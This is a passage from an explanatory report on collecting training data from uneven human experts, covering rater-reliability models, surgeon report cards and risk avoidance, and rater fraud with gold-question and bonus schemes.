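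These conditions suited the method. The researchers made each "demonstrator" by mixing actions from two saved versions of one trained robot, as the theory assumes, and gave the method a rough estimate of the share of good actions. Surgeons, however, make many different kinds of mistake, and a surgical robot can't practise freely on patients. The method also gives each demonstrator one overall level, so it can't represent Ana and Ben as specialists in different stages.

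### Weighting decisions by their results

Another way to use uneven experts is to judge their individual decisions. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation from October 2026, does this for the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each decision gets a weight in three steps:

1. Rate each patient's whole course of treatment, using a model that predicts septic shock, the most dangerous stage. Spread the rating over the individual decisions, so that similar treatments in similar situations get similar credit.
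2. Find the 15 most similar moments among patients who did well and the 15 most similar among patients who went into shock. Compare the treatments that the two groups received. If they were the same, this decision probably wasn't critical.
3. Multiply the credit by the measure of how critical the decision was.

The second step adjusts for risk crudely, by comparing patients only with others who had the same initial risk, high or low. Within the high-risk group, some patients are still much sicker than others, so a treatment can look effective because doctors tend to give it to the healthier ones. Islam acknowledges that such quality ratings may reflect differences in doctors' experience and case mix.

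The new method improved only slightly on an earlier one. On Mayo Clinic records, its F1 score, which measures agreement with the actual treatments, was 0.861, compared with 0.838 for the earlier method. On MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, the two methods performed equally well. These tests measure how well a model predicts what clinicians did, so they can't show whether patients would do better under its advice.

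Islam also used a simpler version to study 244 students who were learning probability from tutoring software. The students chose whether to solve each problem alone, work with the software or read a worked solution. The researchers treated the 94 who learned most as experts and trained models to predict the choices of students in later semesters. A model trained only on the experts had an F1 score of 0.742. Adding the other students with equal weight lowered it to 0.716, while weighting everyone by how much they had learned raised it to 0.782. These differences are uncertain because there were only four rounds of testing. If they hold up, they support giving weaker demonstrators less weight instead of discarding their work.

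### Experts who saw something the model can't

Copying can fail even if the demonstrator is perfect. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds, but drivers also watch the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't record.

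In a simplified version, the right action depends on both the car's position and the light, which is equally likely to be on or off in every position. The driver always does the right thing. A model that perfectly reproduces how often the driver brakes in each position, but brakes without regard to the light, does the right thing only half the time, and more footage wouldn't help.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim work out when a model can safely copy an expert, given a diagram of what causes what. The model needs a set of inputs that accounts for everything influencing both the expert's action and the result. If an expert driver reacts to something that has no other effect on the result, such as a song on the radio, the model doesn't need it as an input.

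Giving the model more information can also make it worse. In one test, a model that copied the expert using only the speed of the car in front matched the expert's results almost exactly. The match became much worse when the model was also given the braking of a car in the next lane. That car's driver responded to the same tail light and to the weather, which also affected the outcome, so the model's actions varied with the weather in a way that the expert's had not.

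Surgeons feel how firmly tissue resists, and emergency doctors notice that a patient looks grey. If the recordings leave out these cues, a skilled demonstrator's choices can look random. ILEED could not distinguish the perfect driver in this example from one who decides whether to brake by tossing a coin. The test by Alur and colleagues can detect such missing information, but for demonstrators a positive result is a reason to record more before copying them.

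### Raters whose reliability depends on the question

Raters' reliability also varies from one subject to another. In the earlier example, nine general raters' guesses about two drug doses drowned out the liver specialist's vote. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let the rationality parameter β depend on the question as well as the rater:

P(rater picks the better reply) = σ(β(rater, question) × gap)

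The expertise problem is deciding whom to ask and what to ask them when the developer doesn't know these values of β. If the model could learn that the nine general raters have a β of zero on questions about livers, it would give their votes on the doses no weight, and its estimate of the gap would rise from 0.18 to the specialist's 2.94.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman measured how much this could matter, using four simulated raters with different specialities. The raters compared clips of a simulated robot, and a reward model learned from their choices. The table shows the final scores on two tasks.

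| Whom the system asked | Which clips it compared | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random rater | Clips that the reward model was unsure about | 396 | 259 |
| The rater with the highest β | Clips that the reward model was unsure about | 756 | 890 |
| The rater with the highest β | Clips similar to each other | 580 | 950 |
| The rater with the highest β | A balance of the two | 794 | 939 |

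Choosing the right rater more than tripled the score for walking. The result for balancing is less certain, because scores varied widely across the five runs. The researchers gave the system the true values of β, which no developer has, so the table shows how much good selection might help rather than what anyone can achieve today.

Researchers have tried having raters compare similar clips because some comparisons span two specialities. If one clip belongs to one rater's field and the other clip to another's, no rater can compare them well. The same problem arises when a prompt asks about both the medical and legal sides of an injury, but a developer can split such a prompt in two.

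Estimating β for every rater and topic takes a lot of data. By the earlier calculation, telling a rater who is right 85% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time takes about 103 trusted questions. Testing 30 doctors on 20 topics would therefore take 61,800 answers. At $15 each, they would cost $927,000, about 14 times the whole budget in the earlier design. If the developer instead estimated one value for each of five specialities on each topic, the cost would fall to about $155,000. Each doctor's score could then start from their speciality's average and move away from it as evidence accumulates.

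Checking how often experts agree with each other takes less work and gives a clue to who is good at what. Two liver specialists who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on about 90% of liver prompts, while someone who guesses agrees with everyone about half the time. Agreement rates can therefore help identify a group of specialists, but not a lone specialist.

### Is the most reliable rater the best one to ask?

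Reliable raters are not always the most informative. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends conferences to a researcher. The researcher values papers on applications at 8, benchmarks at 5 and theory at 1, but the system has to learn these values by asking professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant.

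One conference has 80% applications papers and 20% theory papers, and its average paper is worth 6.6. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, and its average paper is worth 5.6. The most reliable professor, with a β of 50, almost never makes a mistake, so the system soon learns from that professor's answers that applications papers are worth more than benchmark papers, and benchmark papers more than theory papers. But the professor would give the same answers if benchmark papers were worth 7, and then the second conference would have the higher average.

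A rater with a β of 0.8 would be more useful here. That rater prefers applications to benchmarks 92% of the time if benchmarks are worth 5, and 69% of the time if they are worth 7. A couple of dozen answers would usually settle the matter, because the rate of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. If the gap is roughly known, the information that one answer gives about its exact size is

β² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

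where *p* is the chance that the rater picks the better option. This is greatest when β × gap is about 2.4, which means a rater who is right about 92% of the time.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect in a method that calculates, before each question, which rater's answer should most improve its estimates. In a simulation of restaurant recommendations, with 21 raters whose β ranged from 0 to 4, the method learned the true preferences more accurately over 100 questions than methods that always asked the most reliable rater or chose one at random. It began with highly reliable raters to learn which features people like, then moved to less reliable ones to learn how much people like each feature.

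Developers shouldn't take this as a reason to hire worse doctors. The argument only works if raters make more mistakes when the options are close. Someone who knows nothing about livers gets the most dangerous dose wrong as often as a borderline one, so the gap can't be estimated from their mistakes. Barnett and colleagues also assume that each rater's β is known and that nobody has a systematic bias. A developer who wants to know the size of a gap can ask raters for it, as NVIDIA did with its scale from −3 to +3.

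### Deciding when a question is worth its cost

Specialists are expensive, so a system also has to decide when to ask. Freedman and colleagues treat this as part of the same problem. At each step, their system either acts and gets a benefit it can't observe, or asks a rater and pays that rater's fee. It aims for the largest total benefit over time, after fees.

In the simplest example, apples are worth 8 and bananas 2, but the system doesn't know which is better. It averages 5 per turn if it picks at random and gets 8 once it knows the answer. Asking a reliable rater who charges nothing uses up one turn, and the system recovers the lost 5 within two turns. If the rater charges 10, the total loss is 15, which takes five turns to recover. An expensive specialist is therefore worth asking early, about questions that will affect many later decisions.

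Freedman and colleagues tested the approach on a recommendation task and applied it to vaccine trials, in which some tests are more accurate but cost more. On the recommendation task, it did better than methods that query raters only during a fixed period at the start and methods that don't choose which rater to query. They also showed how to estimate β from raters' choices. However, each rater has the same β on every question, so the method can distinguish careful raters from careless ones but can't match a cardiologist to questions about hearts.

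In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the conversation and the rater together, picking the pair that most reduces the overall uncertainty in the reward model's parameters. They prove that, with enough data, this makes the uncertainty as small as possible, and report better results than existing methods in simulations and with language models. This aim differs from getting the most benefit after fees, and suits a company that collects its ratings before training its chatbot.

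### Sending some questions to an AI rater

An AI can also be one of the raters to choose from. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) collected both a human and an AI judgement for each of the roughly 10,000 comparisons in MultiPref, the dataset mentioned earlier. They trained a model to predict how good a reward model trained on a given mixture of the two would be, then searched for the mixture with the best prediction. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, training on the chosen mixture gave results 7–13% better than training on only human or only AI judgements.

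People helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns, which is a more specific rule than sending everything difficult to a person. AI raters have improved a lot since 2024, so the best way to divide prompts between people and AI has probably changed. To find it, a developer would have to collect human and AI judgements again on a sample of prompts. The method also treats the human raters as one group, so a developer can use it to decide that a prompt about drug doses needs a person, but not that it needs a pharmacist.

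### Rating outside one's field

Some companies have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported in *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* that Google had changed the rules for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. The contractors could previously skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidelines, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could skip a prompt only if it was missing information or contained harmful content that required special consent. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms.

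Someone with no medical training can judge whether an answer about a rare disease is clearly written, but a single overall score may mix that judgement with a guess about the facts. If the company training the AI also keeps a note of what the rater is qualified to judge, it can ignore the guess. Otherwise, the guess counts as much as a specialist's judgement.

Letting raters skip whatever they like would bias comparisons between them, as described earlier. A platform can avoid both problems by letting raters pass on a prompt, recording each pass, and sending the prompt to a randomly chosen specialist in the field. It should leave passed prompts out of the rater's accuracy score but track how often the rater passes. A cardiologist saves the company money by passing on every question about tax law, but may not be suited to the job if they pass on half the questions about hearts.

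## How published scores changed which patients surgeons took

Experts who can turn down work may do so to protect their scores. Researchers have studied this most closely in heart bypass surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing risk-adjusted death rates for the operation. These "report cards" may have helped patients find better surgeons, but they may also have led surgeons to turn away the sickest patients.

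New York first gave its results to the *New York Times* in 1990 with the hospitals numbered rather than named, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*. The hospitals' names came out the next day, and figures for individual surgeons followed after a lawsuit. Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

### Why adjusted scores still reward avoidance

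*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons could gain by avoiding sick patients, even though both states adjusted their scores for patients' risk.

Surgeons know things about their patients that the state's database doesn't record. Suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart failure, and the state's model gives each a 4% risk of death. A surgeon who examines them can tell that the risk is 2% for one and 8% for the other. If the surgeon takes only patients like the first, about half as many will die as the model predicts, even though the surgeon is operating no better than before.

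Weak surgeons can also look almost as good as strong ones by operating on healthy patients. Suppose a strong surgeon loses 1% of healthy patients and 8% of sick ones, while a weak surgeon loses 1.2% and 14%. If each operates on 200 healthy patients, they will have about 2 and 2.4 deaths, which is too close to tell them apart. With 200 sick patients, they would have about 16 and 28. The weak surgeon therefore has more to gain from sending sick patients elsewhere. The evidence that skill matters more for sick patients is circumstantial. Dranove and colleagues point out that these patients travel further and pay more to reach good hospitals.

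Finally, a death can worsen a surgeon's score more than a survival improves it. Suppose a surgeon has had four deaths against four expected, and a patient arrives whose risk of dying is exactly 20%. If the patient dies, the surgeon's ratio of observed to expected deaths rises from 1.00 to 1.19. If the patient lives, it falls to 0.95. The average of these results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1.00, so the score is fair. But a surgeon who fears landing at the bottom of a published table more than they value a slightly better score will refuse the patient.

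### Why the researchers followed patients who had no surgery

When surgeons avoid sicker patients, surgery can look safer while more people die. In an invented example, 500 healthier and 500 sicker people have heart disease. Surgery cuts the risk of death from 3% to 2% for the healthier group and from 20% to 10% for the sicker group.

| | Before report cards | After report cards |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on healthier patients | 100 | 180 |
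| Operations on sicker patients | 100 | 20 |
| Death rate among patients who had surgery | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Deaths among all 1,000 people | 104 | 111 |

Risk adjustment would correct the death rate only if the database recorded what made the sicker patients sick.

Dranove and colleagues therefore followed elderly patients on Medicare who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million people, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so report cards on a mostly elective operation shouldn't affect who has one or who reaches hospital. The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states over the same years:

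effect = (change in New York and Pennsylvania) − (change elsewhere)

The researchers measured how ill patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this figure rose 8.5% among heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania and 9.4% elsewhere, so the people who might need surgery changed in similar ways. Among patients who had bypasses, it fell 7.0% in the two states and barely changed elsewhere, so surgeons in those states were operating on healthier people.

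### What happened to heart attack patients

The table shows the estimated effects of the report cards, in percentage points, within a year of the heart attack. The "sicker" patients, about 29% of all patients, had also been in hospital during the previous year. The ranges cover estimates under two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to have an effect. Angioplasty, the main alternative to a bypass, opens a narrowed artery with a balloon.

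| | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | +0.8 to +1.4 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Had an angioplasty | −1.7 to −1.0 | −1.7 to −1.5 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.2 to −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

All of the extra bypasses went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients did worse, with readmissions for heart failure rising by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, on a base of 9.4%. The evidence that more of them died is weaker, because the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two assumptions. Hospital spending rose by about 4%.

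The report cards also seem to have done some good. Heart attack patients at teaching hospitals became considerably sicker on average, while those at other hospitals did not, and patients within each hospital became more alike. If teaching hospitals are better at hard cases, more of the sickest patients were going to the hospitals best able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards harmed patients on balance, at least in the short run.

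An analysis of only the patients who had bypasses gave the opposite result, with one-year mortality falling by about a percentage point. A researcher who ran only that analysis would have called the programme a success.

### How strong is this evidence?

The shift towards healthier surgical patients is well supported. It also appears when New York and Pennsylvania are compared only with neighbouring Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, and when the model allows for New York and Pennsylvania already being on a different trend. In the comparison with the three neighbouring states, the bypass rate among sicker patients fell by about one percentage point.

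The claim that avoidance caused the worse health is harder to establish. For every 1,000 sicker patients, the main estimates imply 15 to 17 fewer angioplasties, almost no change in bypasses and 21 more readmissions for heart failure. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, some of the extra readmissions would remain unexplained. Delay may explain some of these, since about 23 fewer of those 1,000 patients had a catheter test of their arteries within a day. Dranove and colleagues suspect that hospitals also became more cautious in ways the data don't show. But something unrelated may have gone wrong for sick patients in these two states at the same time, and that is hard to rule out with only two reporting states.

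Surgeons' own accounts support the idea that they avoided sick patients. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed cardiologists and heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, and 63% of the surgeons said the reports had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Dranove and colleagues describe these surgeons as accepting only healthier candidates, which is a stronger claim than the surgeons made. Among the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

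In New York, 67% of heart surgeons had refused at least one patient they considered high-risk in the previous year, according to a 2005 paper by Rachel Werner and David Asch quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist. This is weaker evidence that published scores changed surgeons' choices, because a good surgeon should refuse patients who are too ill to benefit from surgery.

*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of New York surgeons about two equally risky patients, one needing a bypass and the other the repair of an acute aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. The state published results only for bypasses, and 66% of surgeons said they would be less likely to take the bypass patient. The comparison isn't perfect, because a dissection is often fatal without surgery, which gives surgeons another reason to accept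 that patient.

### The case for report cards

Supporters of New York's published scores can cite a finding by Hannan and colleagues, recounted by Leivaditis and colleagues, that risk-adjusted mortality after bypass surgery fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. It fell among the best, middle and worst thirds of providers, so the improvement wasn't limited to a few bad hospitals. But the rate counts only patients who had surgery, so surgeons can also lower it by avoiding high-risk patients.

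Even if care did improve, publication may not have been the reason. *Cardiac Surgery Report Cards* (2001), a review of the methods, says it is unclear whether public disclosure or hospitals' internal quality work lowered mortality. Publication also doesn't always help. *The Impact of Public Reporting on Clinical Outcomes* (2016), a systematic review, includes a study of a reporting programme in Cleveland, where deaths fell no faster than in the rest of the state.

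Report cards could work by sending patients to better surgeons. *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery* (2006) found that patients who picked a top performer from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. But providers' results didn't affect their later share of patients. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, which covers New York from 1991 to 1999, however, found that hospitals flagged as poor lost patients, mainly healthier ones, and that their results then improved.

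Surgeons may instead have responded to learning how they compared with their colleagues. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's report cards to separate this motive from the desire to attract patients. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the comparison as to the financial incentive to attract patients. If so, a report shown only to surgeons could produce much of the benefit.

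After New York published a report, 20% of surgeons ranked in the bottom quarter gave up bypass surgery, compared with 5% of the others, according to MDedge. This probably raised the average standard, but a noisy ranking will also have put some competent surgeons in the bottom quarter, especially those whose patients were sicker than the database showed.

### Recording more illness

Surgeons and hospitals can also improve an adjusted score by recording more risk factors, without turning anyone away. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that several risk factors became much more common in New York's records after reporting began. The share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease, for example, more than doubled.

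Suppose a model gives patients a 2% risk of death, or 3% if they have lung disease. A surgeon has operated on 200 patients, and four have died. If the records show lung disease in 14 patients, the model predicts 4.14 deaths, and the surgeon's ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.97. If they show it in 60, the model predicts 4.6 deaths and the ratio falls to 0.87, even though the patients and their care are the same.

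The change in recording can also make a whole state appear to improve, as with the English hospitals described earlier. Some of New York's extra recording was probably honest, because hospitals that used to leave boxes blank now had a reason to fill them in.

Changes in how hospitals recorded patients' risk factors can't explain all of New York's progress. Unadjusted death rates among Medicare patients fell by 33% there between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. But those rates could also have fallen partly because surgeons were choosing healthier patients.

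Surgeons who turn away sicker patients treat a healthier group, but recording more risk factors makes that group look sicker, so the two effects can offset each other in a hospital's own records. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring illness through patients' earlier hospital spending, which a surgeon can't alter by recording more risk factors.

### Angioplasty and exempted patients

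Researchers later looked for the same behaviour among cardiologists who perform angioplasty. In a New York survey reported in HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, 79% agreed that published death rates had influenced some of their decisions about whether to treat a patient. More than four in five agreed that patients who might benefit from the procedure might not receive it.

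The concern is greatest for heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* notes that these patients are less likely to get an angioplasty in states that publish results. Death rates may also be a poor measure of skill at angioplasty. According to *Cause and Preventability of In-Hospital Mortality after PCI*, a review of 1,163 deaths, recent evidence suggests that the procedure rarely kills patients and that most deaths reflect how ill the patients already were.

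In *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019) write that reviews mostly find better outcomes where results are public, though the studies disagree widely. They also report evidence of doctors avoiding risk.

One remedy is to leave the sickest patients out of the scores, as New York did with patients in shock. Leivaditis and colleagues report that exempting heart attack patients in shock was associated with less avoidance, though other high-risk groups may still go without treatment. The exemption makes it harder to find the best doctors, because skill often shows most clearly in hard cases. It also gives doctors a reason to classify borderline patients as exempt.

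Werner and Asch also suggest that report cards could score whether a patient was suitable for surgery, which would reduce the incentive to replace a high-risk patient who needs it with a low-risk one who doesn't. Report cards could also score whether doctors followed good procedures, or be shared only with the doctors being rated.

Dranove and colleagues propose scoring everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, so that a hospital can't improve its score by refusing to operate on a patient it has already admitted. California and Wisconsin published results this way, and the researchers found no robust evidence that surgery shifted between patient groups there. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because those reports used less detailed data and California's began only in 1994.

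### What a training pipeline could borrow

None of these studies involved training an AI, so the lessons for developers are inferences. If a developer drops the experts with the lowest scores, its experts have much the same reason to avoid hard cases as New York's surgeons had, even if the developer never publishes the scores.

The developer should log who declines each task, how long it stayed open, and who eventually did it. A rater can avoid a hard prompt without declining it by leaving it open until the system reassigns it. A surgeon who picks 40 recordings to submit will probably pick the operations that went smoothly, so the developer could ask for recordings of every operation in a fixed period and a list of the patients the surgeon turned down.

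The developer should also calculate a second score that covers every prompt offered to a rater, including those the rater passed on. Accuracy should still leave out passed prompts, as advised earlier, because it should describe the answers a rater gives. Suppose Lena and Tom each get 100 similar prompts.

| | Lena | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 60 | 95 |
| Answered correctly | 57 (95%) | 84 (88%) |
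| Correct out of 100, if a specialist who is right 90% of the time takes the rest | 93 | 88.5 |
| Correct out of 100, if someone who guesses between two options takes the rest | 77 | 86.5 |

Lena has the higher accuracy in both situations, but declining prompts helps only if they go to someone better. She is doing what the developer wants in the first situation, but in the second she is like a surgeon whose refusals leave patients without good treatment.

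The earlier advice to assign prompts at random and have someone other than the expert score their difficulty also applies here, because experts can pick easy cases if they choose their own and can make cases sound harder if they describe them themselves.

Surgeons will always need to refuse some operations, so a developer recording surgeons' work can't rely on assigning patients at random. It could instead record the hardest operations under a separate agreement not to count deaths against the surgeon, and have other surgeons judge the technique from the video. If surgeons turn away the patients who need these operations to protect their scores, there will be no recordings of them, and weighting the data differently later can't make up for that.

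## Checking and paying raters so that effort is worth their while

Raters can collect the fee without doing the work, because picking a reply at random takes one click, the same as picking it after ten minutes' thought.

In 2025, the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme in which specialists were supposed to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded the programme with spam, described in the documents as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid. Clients required degrees for some projects, but a former manager said that nobody verified them and that Scale once added 800 spammers to the manager's team. Scale replied that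 the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had removed spam before customers received anything. The documents and interviews don't show how much of the spam reached Google.

The person doing the work may also not be the one who passed the entry test. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in rater accounts, mostly for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale. People in countries where rater pay is low use accounts from richer countries and split the earnings with the account owners. Some of the trade is a scam, and the reporters paid $100 for an account they never received. Outlier told them that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Someone using another person's account may be good at the job, but the credentials aren't theirs, and the accuracy record may combine several people's work.

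### How often raters let an AI answer

The best measurements of how often paid online workers use AI come from research studies, not AI training. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who took part in paid studies on Prolific with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share didn't rise over time. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

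The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these workers also regularly used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. AI help was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, so higher pay alone may not prevent it.

AI use among participants varies widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones with about 50 people each on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found signs of AI use, such as pasted text, in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate doesn't protect against AI use. Sehgal and colleagues' data suggest this is because researchers approve AI-assisted work about as often as other work. Researchers approved 99.6%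 of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others, and they paid for all 60 submissions in which a worker had visibly ignored a ban on AI.

AI agents that complete studies on their own also seem to be rare. They make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, according to a study that Sehgal and colleagues cite. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* points out, though an outside researcher called the analysis rigorous.

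Companies that sell ratings to AI developers have published nothing comparable, so the evidence about them is anecdotal. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

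A developer wastes a specialist's fee if the specialist copies an AI's answer, which the developer could have got for much less. AI suggestions can also influence raters who don't copy them outright. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, some of them with an AI's suggestions on screen. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels closer to the AI's. When the researchers used those labels to grade the AI, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

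### Checks that careless work can pass

The usual checks measure something that goes along with good work, and a rater can often supply that without the work.

| Check | Careless work that passes | Good work that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per hour | Choosing after a glance | Looking up a drug dose first |
| Minimum time per item | Leaving the page open | Recognising a familiar error at once |
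| Agreement with the majority | Guessing what most raters will pick | Spotting an error that the others missed |
| Recognisable gold questions | Taking care only on those questions | Rejecting a gold answer that is out of date |

If 90% of replies are safe, a rater who marks every reply safe without reading it will agree with an accurate majority of raters 90% of the time.

Speed is also an unreliable sign of AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of those 44 had taken unusually fast completion as a clue. Checking for fast completion would miss many of the cases on Prolific, where AI help was more common on tasks that took longer.

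Simple deterrents have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, none seemed to, but so few had used it without the request that this could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, and the answers got worse. Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended questions, but most raters produce choices and scores. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, scores or other short answers.

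### Building gold questions

A gold question works best if raters can't tell it from an ordinary one. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds on 90 raters. One kind contained an instruction, such as "Please select the first option", and the other looked like an ordinary comparison. Raters who got all the disguised questions right did better on the ordinary items than raters who missed one. The difference was smaller when raters were split by their answers to the questions with instructions.

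Their method for building disguised questions has four steps:

1. Run an existing reward model on the comparisons that raters are about to judge. For each one, it gives a probability *P* that the first reply is better.
2. Keep the comparisons with the largest |*P* − ½|, where the model is most certain.
3. Have experts remove any whose answer is debatable.
4. Mix several dozen, or up to about a hundred, into the rater's ordinary work.

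On most of six public datasets, the reward model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about.

The drawback is that this method picks easy questions. As described earlier, a rater with a low rationality parameter β gets obvious comparisons right but struggles with close ones. Easy gold questions therefore catch raters who don't read the replies but not those who skim them. They also don't catch raters who copy an AI's answers, because an AI model chose questions that were easy for it. To catch those raters, a developer needs questions that specialists have settled and common AI models get wrong. Such questions cost more, and the developer has to replace them as the models improve.

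Raters also mustn't find the answers to the questions used to check them, so a public document is a poor place for an answer key. Scale ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI from public Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

### How large a bonus has to be

Liu and colleagues analyse a simple contract, in which every rater gets a base wage and those who pass the gold questions also get a bonus. The company can't observe effort, so each rater chooses the level that gives the best balance of pay against trouble. Leaving aside raters' dislike of uncertain pay, which the full model includes, taking care is worthwhile if

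bonus × (chance of passing with care − chance of passing without) > cost of taking care

Suppose care raises a rater's accuracy from 75% to 85% but takes two extra hours a week, which the rater values at $50 each. On the earlier 20-question test with a pass mark of 16, care raises the chance of passing from 41% to 83%, so the weekly bonus for passing has to exceed about $240 to make the extra effort worthwhile. The 103-question test separates the two levels of accuracy better. Care raises the chance of passing it from 5% to 80%, so a bonus of about $135 is enough.

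Longer tests let raters aim closer to the pass mark. If the pass mark is 80% and there are 100 gold questions, a rater who gets 90% right passes more than 99% of the time. A rater who gets 86% right still passes about 96% of the time, so there is little reason to aim for 90%. With 1,000 questions, a rater could drop to 83% and still pass more than 99% of the time. A company that wants 90% accuracy has to set the pass mark near 90%. Some raters who do exactly what it wants will then fail through bad luck, so it has to pay raters more to accept that risk.

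This leaves the company worse off than if it could observe effort directly. Liu and colleagues prove that with the best possible bonus scheme and *n* gold questions, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts it by a little more than half.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by several of the same researchers, presents a better scheme. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so quadrupling *n* cuts it by three-quarters. No other kind of contract shrinks the loss faster. With steadily rising pay, one more correct answer is worth the same to every rater, while a bonus gives someone safely above the pass mark no reason to improve. But these results are for raters who calculate their best response and for large numbers of questions, so a company with 40 gold questions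 should try both schemes.

### Asking the same question twice

Many comparisons have no trusted answer because they are matters of taste. The usual alternative is for an expert to inspect some of the rater's work, and Liu, Wang and colleagues show how badly this can go. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. A careful judgement is still one person's opinion. If 60% of people prefer the first reply, a careful rater picks it 60% of the time, and so does the expert. The chance that the two agree is

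(1 + *c̄*η) / 2

where *c̄* is the average of 4(*p* − ½)(*pₑ* − ½), and *p* and *pₑ* are the chances that a careful rater and the expert prefer the first reply.

They propose giving the rater some items twice and checking whether the two answers match. The chance of a match is

½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. The table compares a rater who is always careful with one who flips a coin on a fifth of the items, taking δ as 0.1. The last column is the number of checked items needed to tell them apart, with the same error rates as in the entry-test calculation.

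| Method | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, careless on a fifth | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, when people split 60 to 40 | 52% | 51.6% | about 97,000 |
| Expert, when people split 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 60% | about 2,400 |
| Expert, when people split 90 to 10 | 82% | 75.6% | about 260 |
| Same rater, asked twice | 95% | 86% | about 70 |

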